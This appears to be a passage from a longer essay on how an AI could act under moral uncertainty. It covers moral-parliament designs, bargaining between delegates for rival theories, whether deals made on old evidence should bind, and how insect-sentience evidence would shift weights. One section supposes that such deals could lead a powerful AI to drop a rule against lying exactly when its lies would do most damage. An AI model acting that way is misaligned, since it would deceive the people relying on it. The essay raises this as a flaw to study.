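In one early experiment, the delegates were formulas. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained agents to act on several moral theories at once. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with a separate score from each theory and tested two ways of combining the scores.

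The first method, Nash voting, gives every theory an equal voting budget at the start of a run. At each step, each theory uses part of its budget to vote for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies the votes by the AI's credence in each theory and takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy, not the Nash bargaining solution. The other method, variance voting, prevents tactical voting by applying variance normalization directly to the value that each theory gives each action.

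The agents faced versions of the trolley problem on a small grid. In the simplest one, a trolley was heading for several people, and the agent could divert it towards one bystander. The utilitarian theory counted everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counted only harm that the agent caused. Under Nash voting, each theory spent its whole budget because there was no later vote to save it for, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of how many people were on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve, the theories saved votes for the case where more was at stake.

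In another version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing the man ranked first under utilitarianism and doing nothing ranked first under deontology, but diverting the trolley was a tolerable second choice under both. Apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never selected this compromise, while variance voting did when the credences in the two theories were fairly close.

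Variance voting had a different weakness. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm hundreds of people. Although it was never the best option under either theory, adding it changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing in many cases, just as the rat research changed Abdullah's choice of grant. Nash voting was unaffected, but training with it was often unstable.

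These results show how much a parliament depends on deals. Under Nash voting, the theories competed and could not make binding agreements, so it isn't surprising that they missed the compromise. Variance voting did reach it, but once the variances settle, the agent maximizes a single weighted sum, as a fixed successor would.

The experiments were more encouraging about moral learning. Ecoffet and Lehman showed that designers can train an agent on many different credences and then change its credences without retraining it. They left the question of how an agent might revise its own credences to future work.

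Language models can represent a moral theory without anyone first reducing it to a formula. In the design where each delegate drafts, rewrites and scores answers, the developers have so far tested only the scoring. They gave Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 moral questions with answers and human scores for how well each answer fitted deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The models then scored 20 more answers, and their total squared error was 57% lower than when they gave a single score without seeing examples. This suggests that examples help the models imitate human scores, but the test involved no bargaining.

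In the full design, the machine weights each delegate's scores by credence, and the answer with the highest total wins. Newberry and Ord call this kind of rule range voting and describe expected choiceworthiness as a parliament that uses it without negotiation. The delegates in this design can still influence the result by rewriting each other's answers, but they can't trade a concession on one question for support on another. Like Ecoffet and Lehman's theories, they also can't change the voting rule or replace the parliament.

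## Whether deals made on old evidence should bind

Delegates often make a deal before they know a fact that matters to it, and when the AI learns the fact, one of them usually regrets agreeing. A successor of either kind still carries out the deal, because the deal determined its weights. A parliament that stays in office could cancel the deal, and the philosopher Harry Lloyd has argued that it sometimes should.

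### Tom and Eve

Wei Dai, a contributor to the LessWrong forum, posed the problem in 2014 with two imaginary people. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about her own near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support at least 3^^^3 computer operations and a 50% chance that it can support only about 10^120. Dai made up these odds for illustration. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with more than seven trillion 3s.

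Tom and Eve make a deal. If the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, which is $1 million. If it is large, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Eve expects to gain $450,000, and Tom expects to lose the same amount. But Tom thinks a dollar can do far more good in a large universe, where it might help create a vastly larger number of worthwhile lives. He gains from the deal as long as a dollar there does more than ten times as much good.

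Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same kind of trade. Suppose an AI gives equal credence to a long-term theory and a near-term theory, and their delegates have one budget to divide. The near-term delegate values the whole budget at 1 whether the universe is small or large. The long-term delegate values it at 1 in a small universe and 1,000 in a large one. For both, value is proportional to the amount spent, and each controls half the budget if they make no deal.

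| Arrangement | Long-term share, small universe | Long-term share, large universe | Long-term delegate expects | Near-term delegate expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50% | 50% | 250 | 0.5 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0% | 75% | 375 | 0.625 |

Both delegates prefer the deal. But if the universe turns out to be small, the AI will spend nothing on the long-term theory, even though it still thinks the two theories are equally likely to be true.

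Dai thought his own parliament might be in this position. People had once believed that the universe might support unlimited computation, but by 2014 the best guess was that it could not. If his delegates had made deals while the question was open, the ones who cared about vast futures would have traded away their votes in the universe he actually lived in. Yet he still cared about how much of this universe's resources would be wasted. Perhaps his parliament hadn't been running then, or his delegates hadn't been clever enough to make the trade. He wondered whether he should now act as if they had made it.

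### Deals that nobody made

Updateless decision theory suggests that he should. Under this theory, an agent should follow the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence, even if the evidence shows that the plan turned out badly for it. Dai returned to the idea in a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, where he noted that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject the argument. In the 2014 discussion, he had given some of his own doubts, saying that the conclusion was counterintuitive, that the theory might be wrong, and that nobody knew what its mathematics implied for human beings.

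It is also unclear how much the delegates should pretend not to know. In one later forum post, they bargain before they know any physics. If the universe might be infinite, delegates who add up value across all lives might trade away their influence over every finite world. If the AI then learned that its world was finite, it would give those delegates no influence. The delegates would have made a different deal if they had known some physics when they started bargaining.

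The same post shows that such trades needn't involve cosmology. A theory that forbids lying might give equal weight to every agent's conduct, but a theory that adds up good consequences gives the most weight to agents with a lot of influence. In the post's example, the least influential 75% of agents carry 75% of the weight under the rule-based theory but only about 38% under the other. Before an AI knows how influential it will be, its delegates might agree that the rule-based theory will guide it unless it ends up in the top quarter. An AI that became powerful would then stop following the rule against lying when its lies could do the most damage.

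Dai saw a dilemma in whether to allow trades. If a parliament forbids them, the agent using it will sometimes choose an option when every theory ranks another at least as high. If the parliament allows them, the agent can end up ignoring a theory it still finds credible. Dai said this had made him more sceptical of the moral parliament, although he thought other methods for handling moral uncertainty might face the same problem. He also considered the possibility that there is no right way to act under moral uncertainty.

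Another participant replied that ordinary learning already does what the deal was meant to do. Suppose a philanthropist plans to split her money evenly between short-term and long-term causes, then learns that the universe is vast. The long-term causes now look more valuable, so she should give them more, whatever her past self would have agreed to. This works if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, but not in a parliament that starts Nash bargaining afresh, because higher stakes across the board don't give a delegate a larger share. The long-term delegate would get half the budget in either universe, so it can do better in the large one only by making a deal in advance.

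### The dead hand of past evidence

In a comment on Plant's essay about bargaining, Lloyd agreed that Dai had found a real problem. He imagined two delegates who make a deal that benefits one of them only if an unlikely event happens. The event happens, and the agent discovers that it had looked unlikely only because the earlier evidence was poor. The deal now requires the agent to follow a theory it thinks is probably false, so Lloyd described the agent as governed by the "dead hand" of its past evidence.

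One solution is to honour only the contracts that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known what the agent knows now. Lloyd formalises this in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper from a 2022 fellowship at the Happier Lives Institute. Each time the agent has to choose, it reconstructs all the bargaining so far as if it had always had its present evidence and credences, so a theory that it has largely abandoned can't keep benefiting from old contracts.

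Lloyd doesn't require the delegates to have actually made a deal. He thinks an agent that fails to carry out the first half of a swap should still carry out the second half. His proposal, like updateless reasoning, therefore allows imaginary deals to guide the agent, but Lloyd evaluates them with current evidence rather than earlier evidence.

In their 2025 article, Lloyd, Kaczmarek and Plant leave this repair out of the main text, but they do discuss how many decisions the delegates should settle together. They propose that the delegates bargain over whatever plans the agent can decide on at the time. A human can't decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so their delegates couldn't bargain over one. But an AI might be able to decide on a plan that covers almost everything it could ever learn, in which case its delegates could make all of Dai's trades at once.

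### What the repair leaves of the gains

The repair preserves swaps between decisions that the delegates know they will face. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of a resource to spend now and will receive another 100 later. The project that matters most under one theory is available only now, and the project that matters most under the other is available only later. If each delegate spends half the resource each time, both end up with a value of 750. If one spends all the units now and the other spends all of them later, both end up with 1,100. Since no fact was in doubt, the delegates would make the same deal with hindsight.

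Insurance is more vulnerable. In another example, the later 100 units have only a 20% chance of arriving. If they arrive, one delegate will want to spend its half on something its rival thinks is terrible. The rival therefore gives up control of its 50 units now. In return, the first delegate, acting as the insurer, promises to spend about 25 of its later 50 units in a way the rival likes.

If the later units do arrive, Lloyd's repair requires the insurer to redirect only about 5 units instead of 25, because the insurer would have demanded more in return if it had known they would arrive. The table compares what the delegates can expect before they know whether the units will arrive. The last row follows from Lloyd's figures, although he doesn't calculate it.

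| Arrangement | Threatened delegate expects | Insurer expects |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 0 | 100 |
| Insurance, honoured as agreed | 35.7 | 114.7 |
| Insurance, rewritten with hindsight | −32.9 | 142.9 |

If a threatened delegate expected the repair, it would refuse to buy the insurance, and both delegates would be worse off than if the AI honoured the contract. In Lloyd's model, the delegates always believe that their contracts will be enforced, so they would make the deal anyway. Delegates in a working AI could probably learn how the AI treats old contracts, and would then stop trusting such contracts.

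The insurance example also differs from the case Lloyd used to motivate the repair, in which the agent's earlier evidence was poor. The delegates may have been right to put the chance at 20%, and the unlikely event simply happened. An insurance company would never have sold a policy on a house it knew would burn down, but that doesn't justify cutting the payout after the fire. A narrower repair could cancel only deals based on probabilities that were unreasonable at the time. It would leave the delegates' insurance in place, along with Tom and Eve's deal if an even chance was a reasonable estimate when they made it.

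Lloyd's version cancels the deal between the long-term and near-term delegates completely. Once the AI knows that the universe is small, it can see that the long-term delegate would have had nothing to gain from giving up its half of the budget. If the universe is large, the same is true of the near-term delegate. Each delegate therefore gets half the budget either way, and their expectations fall back to 250 and 0.5. This doesn't resolve Dai's dilemma, because the AI ends up with an arrangement that both delegates thought was worse than the deal.

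The repair also undoes the swap that the city's delegates made before they knew whether the AI would have to decide about cameras or hospitals. The delegate who lost out would not have agreed to the swap if they had known which decision was coming, so each delegate's expected value falls from 5 back to 2.75.

The loss is smaller when similar decisions come up many times. If the city's AI makes a hundred of these decisions, and 48 turn out to be about cameras and 52 about hospitals, both delegates would still have wanted the swap. The loss from the repair is therefore greatest when a deal depends on one large fact, such as the size of the universe.

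A parliament that stays in office could adopt Lloyd's repair, but a fixed successor does the opposite. Suppose its weights count the near-term delegate's utility ten times as much as the long-term delegate's. The successor then spends the whole budget on the near-term theory in a small universe, where that theory scores 10 against 1, and on the long-term theory in a large one, where the long-term theory scores 1,000 against 10. It makes the kind of trade Tom and Eve wanted without recording a contract. But it can't reconsider its weights after learning which universe it is in, so anyone who objects to being bound by old evidence should object to a fixed successor too.

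### Different stakes and different beliefs

Tom and Eve agree about the probabilities but trade because they care about different things, so both can expect to gain without either being wrong about the universe. Alice and Bob, however, bet on the colour of a cake because each expected to win, and only one of them could be right. Lloyd's repair cancels both deals once the facts are known, but there are good reasons to treat the trade and the bet differently.

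Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that a group shouldn't have to follow its members' unanimous preferences when the members hold those preferences for conflicting reasons. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. Suppose victory is worth 10 to either side, defeat is worth −10, and fighting itself takes 3 from each side whatever the result. If each side gives itself an 80% chance of winning, each expects a gain of 3. But the winner's 10 and the loser's −10 cancel out, so the war leaves the two sides 6 worse off in total.

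The economics paper *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) proposes a test that separates the two kinds of agreement. Everyone must prefer the change given their own beliefs, and there must also be a single set of probabilities under which everyone would prefer it. Nobody has to actually believe those probabilities.

The war fails this test because each side would want to fight only if its chance of winning were above 65%, and the two chances can't both be that high. The bet on the cake also fails, because Alice prefers it to an even split only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if that chance is below one third. Tom and Eve's deal passes because they already share a belief that makes it attractive to both.

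*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) suggests a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the change under each person's beliefs, not only their own. Suppose one delegate sells another insurance against a cold winter. The seller gains if the chance of a cold winter is below 50%, and the buyer gains if it is above 40%. If the seller thinks the chance is 30% and the buyer thinks it is 60%, they will agree to the sale. The sale passes the no-betting test, since both would gain if the chance were 45%. But it fails the stricter test, since the buyer would lose if the seller's estimate were right.

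An AI that makes its own forecasts could use a third test, allowing the sale only if it forecasts that both delegates would gain. This would prevent them from exploiting each other's mistakes, though it would work only as well as the AI's forecasts.

The no-betting test supports a fixed successor over one with shifting weights. A fixed successor can carry out trades between delegates whose stakes differ, and shifting weights add only the ability to settle bets between delegates whose beliefs differ. The earlier bet on a cold winter fails the test because no shared forecast could have made both delegates prefer it to a fixed split.

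The same test weakens one argument for keeping the parliament, that delegates certain of their own theories would all support new elections. In the example with theories A and B, A's delegate prefers an election only if the chance of a result in A's favour is above about 60%, and B's delegate prefers one only if that chance is below about 49%. No single probability meets both conditions, so their agreement is spurious. The AI can still have a good reason to hold elections, but the delegates' unanimous support doesn't justify them.

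The reasoning behind the test also fits awkwardly with moral theories. Gilboa and colleagues accept trade based on different tastes "because tastes cannot be wrong", whereas a trade based on conflicting beliefs may show that somebody has made a mistake. But moral theories can be wrong, and if two delegates' theories contradict each other, at least one theory is mistaken even if the delegates agree on all the facts. So even when the test shows that a deal isn't a bet about the facts, it doesn't settle whether the AI should keep honouring the deal after finding a strong argument against one of the theories.

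It may also be too strict for delegates who don't have exact probabilities. In a later paper, *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that requiring a single set of shared probabilities might rule out too much when people face ambiguity, meaning they can't settle on one probability for each outcome. This could affect a delegate for a cautious theory that judges plans by their worst outcomes.

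### The limits of respecting every delegate

The designers might still want a successor that always respects unanimity, including agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs. Results in economics show how hard this is. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, traces them to work by Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979 and by Mongin in the 1990s. Their results assume that the group, like each of its members, has one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the members' beliefs differ, such a group can respect all their unanimous preferences only by letting one member dictate.

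A robot that gives Alice and Bob equal, fixed weights prefers to split the cake evenly, although both of them prefer the bet. Changing the robot's forecast doesn't resolve this conflict, because the bet gives exactly one of them the whole cake whatever colour the cake is.

Nakamura asked whether the problem would go away if people's beliefs were less exact. In his model, a person can consider many probabilities and find some more plausible than others. The person ranks one option above another only if the comparison holds under all of them, with more allowance for error where a probability seems less plausible. The group's ranking can also be incomplete, and it can break the rule that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

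Even so, the group has to ignore someone, giving them a weight of zero, unless at least one set of probabilities is among those everyone considers most plausible. The result assumes that each person cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. Suppose the human-centred delegate's most plausible estimates for the chance of a cold winter run from 30% to 40%, while the all-animals delegate's run from 41% to 60%. A successor covered by the theorem would have to ignore one of them, even if both thought 40.5% was almost as plausible as their own estimates. If the second range started at 40% instead, the successor would no longer have to ignore either delegate under the theorem.

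A successor with shifting weights avoids this result because how much it values an outcome can depend on the situation. It values giving Alice the whole cake more after seeing red than after seeing green, whereas the theorem requires the value to be the same in both cases. The impossibility results therefore support shifting weights if the successor must respect every unanimous preference. Anyone who accepts Mongin's argument will instead take them as a reason to drop that requirement when the agreement is spurious, so that a successor with fixed weights can give every delegate some weight.

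Giving all the delegates the AI's own beliefs would prevent ordinary bets, but might not be enough if those beliefs are vague. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* illustrates this with two politicians, Ann and Bob, who are considering a reform. In one future, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are reversed. The status quo is worth 0 to both. Ann and Bob agree that the chance of the future that favours Ann could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

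If the chance is 80%, Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, so she can't say that the status quo is at least as good for her. Bob can't say so for himself either, because he would expect to gain 10 if the chance were 20%. If a group must withhold a judgement whenever all its members do, Ann and Bob as a group can't say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even though the reform leaves them worse off by a total of 40 in either future.

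The paper proves that this rule leads to another kind of exclusion, in which the group can take account of only one person's values, or only the values of people who share a single exact probability for every event. A vague forecast doesn't meet that condition, even if the whole parliament shares it. To avoid this exclusion, the paper recommends applying the rule only when everyone values the relevant outcomes the same way. Delegates for rival moral theories rarely do, so the restricted rule would seldom require a successor to withhold judgement just because all the delegates had.

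## Whether evidence of insect sentience would shift the weights

Evidence that insects feel pain would change the weights only in a shifting-weight successor, and only if the two delegates had given that evidence different probabilities. Much of the evidence is already public, and researchers who have read the same studies still disagree about what it shows.

### The evidence so far

On April 19, 2024, a group of biologists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. They wrote that there is "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects (Quanta Magazine, *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare*, 2024). They gave no probability, but in a passage quoted by Scientific American they called the possibility "irresponsible to ignore" in decisions affecting an animal. According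 to The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world*, scientists at the launch argued, at times heatedly, about the state of the science and whether to release a statement at all. The declaration later reached 480 signatories, but *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* calls it a "broad overstatement" that could hurt research.

Most experiments on insect sentience concern pain. Researchers distinguish pain, an unpleasant experience, from nociception, the ability to detect harmful stimuli and react by reflex. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) assessed six orders of insects against eight criteria for telling the two apart. ScienceAlert's *Crickets Respond to Injuries in a Way That Suggests They Feel Pain* lists the criteria. Some concern the nervous system, such as whether harm receptors connect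 to brain regions that combine information from different sources. Others concern behaviour, such as whether an animal tends its wounds or accepts some harm in return for a reward.

Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six of the criteria, which Gibbons and colleagues call strong evidence for pain. Bees, wasps and ants met four. The review covered more than 300 studies, according to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023). The review found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, but for many insects, especially young ones, nobody had done the relevant experiments.

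Some of those gaps are closing. Most earlier research on insect pain dealt with bees, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?*, but in May 2026 a team at the University of Sydney published a study of house crickets. The team tested 40 males and 40 females, each under three conditions: a touch on one antenna with a probe heated to 65 °C, a touch with an unheated probe, and no touch. The people scoring the results didn't know which treatment a cricket had received. Crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the antenna after the hot probe, and they groomed it for about four times as long, according to two of the researchers in Down To Earth's *370 billion crickets are farmed for food every year*. The preprint, *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, reports that neither the cricket's sex nor the stressfulness of its surroundings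 made a difference.

Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, looked for longer-lasting effects in black garden ants. They anaesthetized 300 ants, then cut the end off one leg on 100 of them, burned the same part on another 100, and only handled the rest. They later put the ants on a hot plate and raised the temperature in steps. Four days after the injury, the amputated ants sped up at 36 °C, while the uninjured ones did so only at 38 °C. In vertebrates, reacting to normally harmless heat after an injury is an established sign of heightened pain sensitivity.

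The results for the burned ants were mixed. They began to spend more time moving at a lower temperature than the uninjured ants did, but began to speed up at a higher one. By then, 30 of the burned ants had died, compared with 13 of the uninjured ants. Vorjans and colleagues think the burns probably made it hard to walk. They call their results "far from conclusive", but think chronic, pain-like responses across insects are now more likely.

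Other researchers have looked for signs of positive feelings. *Shared feelings?* (Mendl, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Romero-Gonzalez and colleagues, who taught bumblebees that flowers of one colour held sugar and flowers of another held only water. When the bees were then shown flowers of an in-between colour, those that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to them sooner than those that hadn't, with 24 bees in each group. People in a good mood show a similar bias when they judge something ambiguous.

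The sugar might have just made the bees more active, so the team ran another version, with 48 bees per group, in which each bee had to choose between two arms of a maze. The rewarded bees again made the more optimistic choice. Bees that had merely spent 30 seconds with a rewarded bee also became quicker to visit the in-between flowers, unless the two had met in the dark. Mendl thinks the experiment shows that one bee's state can influence another's, but he points out that researchers can only infer whether a bee consciously feels anything.

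Sceptics accept many of these findings but dispute what they mean. *Honeybee Sentience*, a 2025 review, treats the prolonged grooming of wounds as a protective reflex and says it isn't conclusive evidence of vertebrate-like pain. Standard tests of consciousness have also had "mixed or limited success" in insects, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*, though this may be because the tests don't suit the animals. *Two critiques of Rethink Priorities’ Moral Weights project* raises a more basic objection. If simple circuits can produce anxiety-like behaviour in a bee without any conscious experience, then thirty such behaviours are no more evidence of feeling than one. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* counters that only humans can report their emotions in words, so the problem is no harder for insects than for other nonhuman animals.

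### Putting a probability on it

In 2019, Waldhorn, Davis, Hurford and Schukraft of Rethink Priorities each explained what they had concluded from the same review of 53 possible signs of sentience. Davis largely disregarded conditioned learning because it occurs even in the lower body of a mouse with a severed spine. Hurford now thought many invertebrates were much more likely to be conscious than he had previously believed, but he suspected that scientists tend to publish startling results. Waldhorn ranked the animals without giving numbers, and Schukraft argued that publishing numbers would do more harm than good.

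In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, Duffy later combined the judgements of three of the four into starting probabilities. She then raised an animal's probability if it showed more signs of sentience than people show through unconscious processes, and lowered it if it showed fewer.

| Insect | Average before adjustment | Average after | Range after (5th to 95th percentile) |
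|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.04 to 0.91 |
| Ants | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.58 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.57 |
| Cockroaches | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.02 to 0.57 |
| Silkworms | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.002 to 0.24 |

The adjustment lowered the average for four of these five insects, partly because Duffy counted a sign as absent whenever nobody knew whether the animal had it. This penalizes rarely studied insects. She also deliberately weakened the adjustment with a formula she describes as somewhat arbitrary. The ranges are wide enough for one delegate to put cockroaches at 0.02 and another at 0.4.

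### What a passed test would do

Suppose the human-centred delegate gives insect sentience a probability of 0.02 and the all-animals delegate gives it 0.4. All the studies above came out before the delegates made their deal, so both probabilities already reflect them. The successor's weights change only in response to what it observes after the deal.

The successor now runs a new behavioural test. Both delegates think that insects will pass with probability 0.8 if they are sentient and 0.2 if they aren't. They therefore give a pass these probabilities:

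All-animals delegate: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

Human-centred delegate: 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.212

If the insects pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.44/0.212, so the all-animals delegate's weight relative to the other delegate's grows about 2.1-fold. The table shows the effect of more tests, assuming the results are independent of each other given whether insects are sentient.

| Results | Change in the all-animals delegate's relative weight | All-animals delegate's new probability of sentience | Human-centred delegate's new probability |
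|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | × 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Three passes | × 11.6 | 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Five passes | × 19.1 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| One failure | × 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Three failures | × 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

The shift slows because the delegates come to agree. After five passes, both are nearly sure that insects are sentient, so they make almost the same prediction about a sixth test. The relative weight can't rise above 20 times its starting value (0.4/0.02), however many tests the insects pass, or fall below about 0.61 times that value (0.6/0.98), however many they fail.

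The human-centred delegate doesn't regain its weight by changing its mind. After five passes it thinks insects are 95% likely to be sentient, but it has still lost most of its relative weight because it started out so sceptical. The maximum increase would have been fourfold if it had started at a probability of 0.1. If it had started at zero, it would never have changed its mind, and the increase would have had no limit.

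By the human-centred delegate's own forecast, these limits are fair to it, even though it can lose far more than it can gain. It expects the evidence to count against insect sentience, and gives a 21.2% chance that the other delegate's relative weight will rise 2.1-fold and a 78.8% chance that it will fall to 0.71 of its present value. Averaged over those chances, the relative weight does not change.

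### Why real experiments would count for less

The calculation assumes that insects are four times as likely to pass the test if they are sentient as they would be if they were not. Few real tests are likely to be that informative. If insects that were not sentient would still pass 60% of the time, one pass would raise the all-animals delegate's relative weight only 1.13-fold, and three passes would raise it 1.5-fold.

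Three tests can also give no more evidence than one. If grooming a wound, avoiding heat and learning from shocks all depend on the same simple circuit, insects that pass one of these tests will probably pass the others. If passing the first guaranteed passing the other two, the relative weight would rise only 2.1-fold after all three, instead of 11.6-fold. The argument that thirty behaviours may be no better than one therefore also applies to the successor's weights.

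Publication bias weakens the evidence further. Suppose ten laboratories each run the test once and publish only if the insects pass. Even if insects aren't sentient, there is an 89% chance that at least one laboratory will publish a pass. Knowing this, the all-animals delegate puts the chance of a published pass at about 94%, and the other delegate puts it at about 89%. If the successor learns only that somebody has published a pass, the all-animals delegate's relative weight rises by about 5%.

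The delegates also have to make predictions detailed enough to cover any result. For example, it isn't obvious whether the burned ants passed, since one measure suggested heightened sensitivity and the other suggested the opposite. The successor needs each delegate's prediction, made beforehand, of how likely that combination was. Hurford wanted to publish his probabilities from before and after the 2019 review, but he had not recorded the earlier ones and had to reconstruct them. A delegate that reconstructed its prediction after seeing the results would have an incentive to remember it as more accurate than it was.

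Human institutions also have trouble turning such evidence into decisions. British law has recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient since 2022, but Veit (2026) explains in *Breaking News* that there is no set process for deciding when evidence about other animals should prompt a review. He was one of 126 academics and professionals who asked ministers for such a process in November 2026. A shifting-weight successor would have a rule for responding to new evidence, but the rule tests the delegates' forecasts, and a delegate that thinks insects feel nothing can still forecast their behaviour well.

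### Agreeing about behaviour but not sentience

Suppose the human-centred delegate thinks wound-grooming is a reflex unrelated to feeling. It might then put the probability that insects pass at 0.44 whether or not they are sentient, the same as the all-animals delegate's overall forecast. If the insects pass, the all-animals delegate's probability of sentience rises from 0.4 to 0.73, while the human-centred delegate's stays at 0.02. This widens their disagreement about sentience, but the weights don't change, because both delegates gave a pass the same probability and the likelihood ratio is therefore 1.

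A sceptic can even gain weight from a pass. If the human-centred delegate thought the reflex so useful that almost any insect would have it, it might give a pass a probability of 0.9. The all-animals delegate gave a pass only 0.44, so its weight relative to the human-centred delegate would fall by about half. A result like the one with the crickets, which the researchers regard as support for insect pain, would then reduce the weight of the all-animals delegate, even though it is the only delegate that cares about crickets.

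Conversely, the weights can shift between delegates who agree about sentience. Two delegates might both give insect sentience a probability of 0.4 but disagree about how insects' nerves work, so that one gives a pass a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.3. A pass would then double the first delegate's weight relative to the second's.

### Agreeing about sentience but not its importance

If both delegates start with a 0.4 probability that insects are sentient and interpret the test the same way, they agree on the probability of every possible series of results. A hundred passes would convince both that insects are sentient but leave the weights unchanged, and the human-centred delegate would still assign no value to what insects feel.

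The delegate's theory doesn't require it to doubt that insects are sentient. A person can believe that a bee feels pain and also believe that they have no duty to prevent it. The gap between the two delegates' estimates, 0.02 and 0.4, must therefore have some other source, such as differently trained models. The gap disappears if both delegates use the AI's own forecasts.

Delegates who agree that insects matter can still disagree about how much. Duffy also estimated welfare ranges, which compare the span between an animal's best and worst possible experiences with the same span for a human. Her average for bees was about 0.15, with a range from 0 to 0.45, after allowing for the chance that they feel nothing. Schukraft pointed out in 2019 that a 25% chance of sentience for some insects and a 95% chance for birds wouldn't show which animals to help. The choice also depends on how many days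 of an insect's life are worth a day of a bird's. Behavioural tests may eventually narrow down what a bee can feel, but they can't show how much its suffering should count against another creature's.

### Weight won on other questions

The successor also changes the weights based on forecasts that have nothing to do with insects. Critch and Russell give the example of a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, a fact on which neither party would base any important decision. Suppose the all-animals delegate had given 1958, the correct year, a probability of 0.9, and the human-centred delegate had given it 0.3. When the successor looked up the answer, the all-animals delegate's relative weight would triple. That increase would help insects more than a passed test of whether they feel pain would.

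Small forecasting errors on other subjects could just as easily cancel the effect of the insect tests on the weights. If the all-animals delegate gave a fair coin a 60% chance of heads, as the trader did, and the human-centred delegate gave it 50%, about 120 tosses, half of them heads, would undo the 11.6-fold gain from three passes. After 150 such tosses, the all-animals delegate would have lost more than it could gain from any number of passes. If the AI made thousands of observations a day, the weights would soon depend mostly on which delegate was better at forecasting in general.

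The best reply is that the delegates took all this into account when they bargained over the initial weights. Each counted the bets it expected to win as part of its gain from the deal. Each also knew the other's beliefs, so neither can complain afterwards that it didn't know what it was betting on. On this view, a delegate may use weight won on one question to influence an unrelated one, just as someone who wins $100 betting on Michael Jackson's birth year may spend it on protecting insects.

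The delegates could agree to count only observations about insects, but they would generally be giving up other bets that each expected to win. They could also share what they know before they sign. Critch and Russell suggest that principals might do this in exchange for adjustments to the weights. For example, the all-animals delegate could explain its evidence about insects and receive a slightly higher initial weight. If the human-centred delegate then raised its own estimate to 0.4, the two would no longer be betting on sentience.

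The reply shows that the deal doesn't cheat either delegate, but it is less reassuring for the AI. After the AI looks up the birth year, its credence in the all-animals theory is still 0.2, yet that theory now has three times as much relative weight. Restricting the bets to insects wouldn't remove this problem. A delegate that misjudges how crickets will react to a hot probe is wrong about crickets, but its theory that only people matter could still be true.

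## What each design would do for insects once the evidence arrives

The discovery that insects are sentient could redirect an AI's whole budget even if the delegates' weights stayed the same. An earlier deal between the delegates, in which each gave way in the case that mattered less to it, would be enough.

Suppose the human-centred delegate and the all-animals delegate both put the probability that insects are sentient at 0.1. The AI will learn the answer and then divide one budget between people and animals. The human-centred delegate values a full budget for people at 1 either way. The all-animals delegate values a full budget for animals at 1,000 if insects are sentient and at 1 if they aren't. Smaller amounts are worth proportionally less. The credences are still 0.8 and 0.2, and both delegates still get nothing without a deal. To keep the sums short, the example leaves out the all-animals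 delegate's concern for people. The results depend on these assumed numbers and aren't findings about any existing system.

### The deal

If the delegates bargain after the answer arrives, the Nash bargaining solution gives animals 20% of the budget whatever the answer is, because higher stakes alone don't increase a delegate's influence. Before the answer arrives, the human-centred delegate therefore expects 0.8, and the all-animals delegate expects 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.2, or about 20.2.

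They could instead bargain now over both cases together. If animals get a share s when insects are sentient and a share n when they aren't, the delegates choose s and n to maximize

(1 − 0.1s − 0.9n)^0.8 × (100s + 0.9n)^0.2

The first bracket is what the human-centred delegate expects, and the second is what the all-animals delegate expects. The all-animals delegate gains a thousand times as much from a given share of the budget if insects are sentient than if they aren't, so any money it gets should go to it in that case first. With n at zero, the product would keep rising until s reached 2, but s can't exceed 1, so animals get the whole budget if insects are sentient. Raising n above zero would then only lower the product, so animals get nothing if insects aren't sentient.

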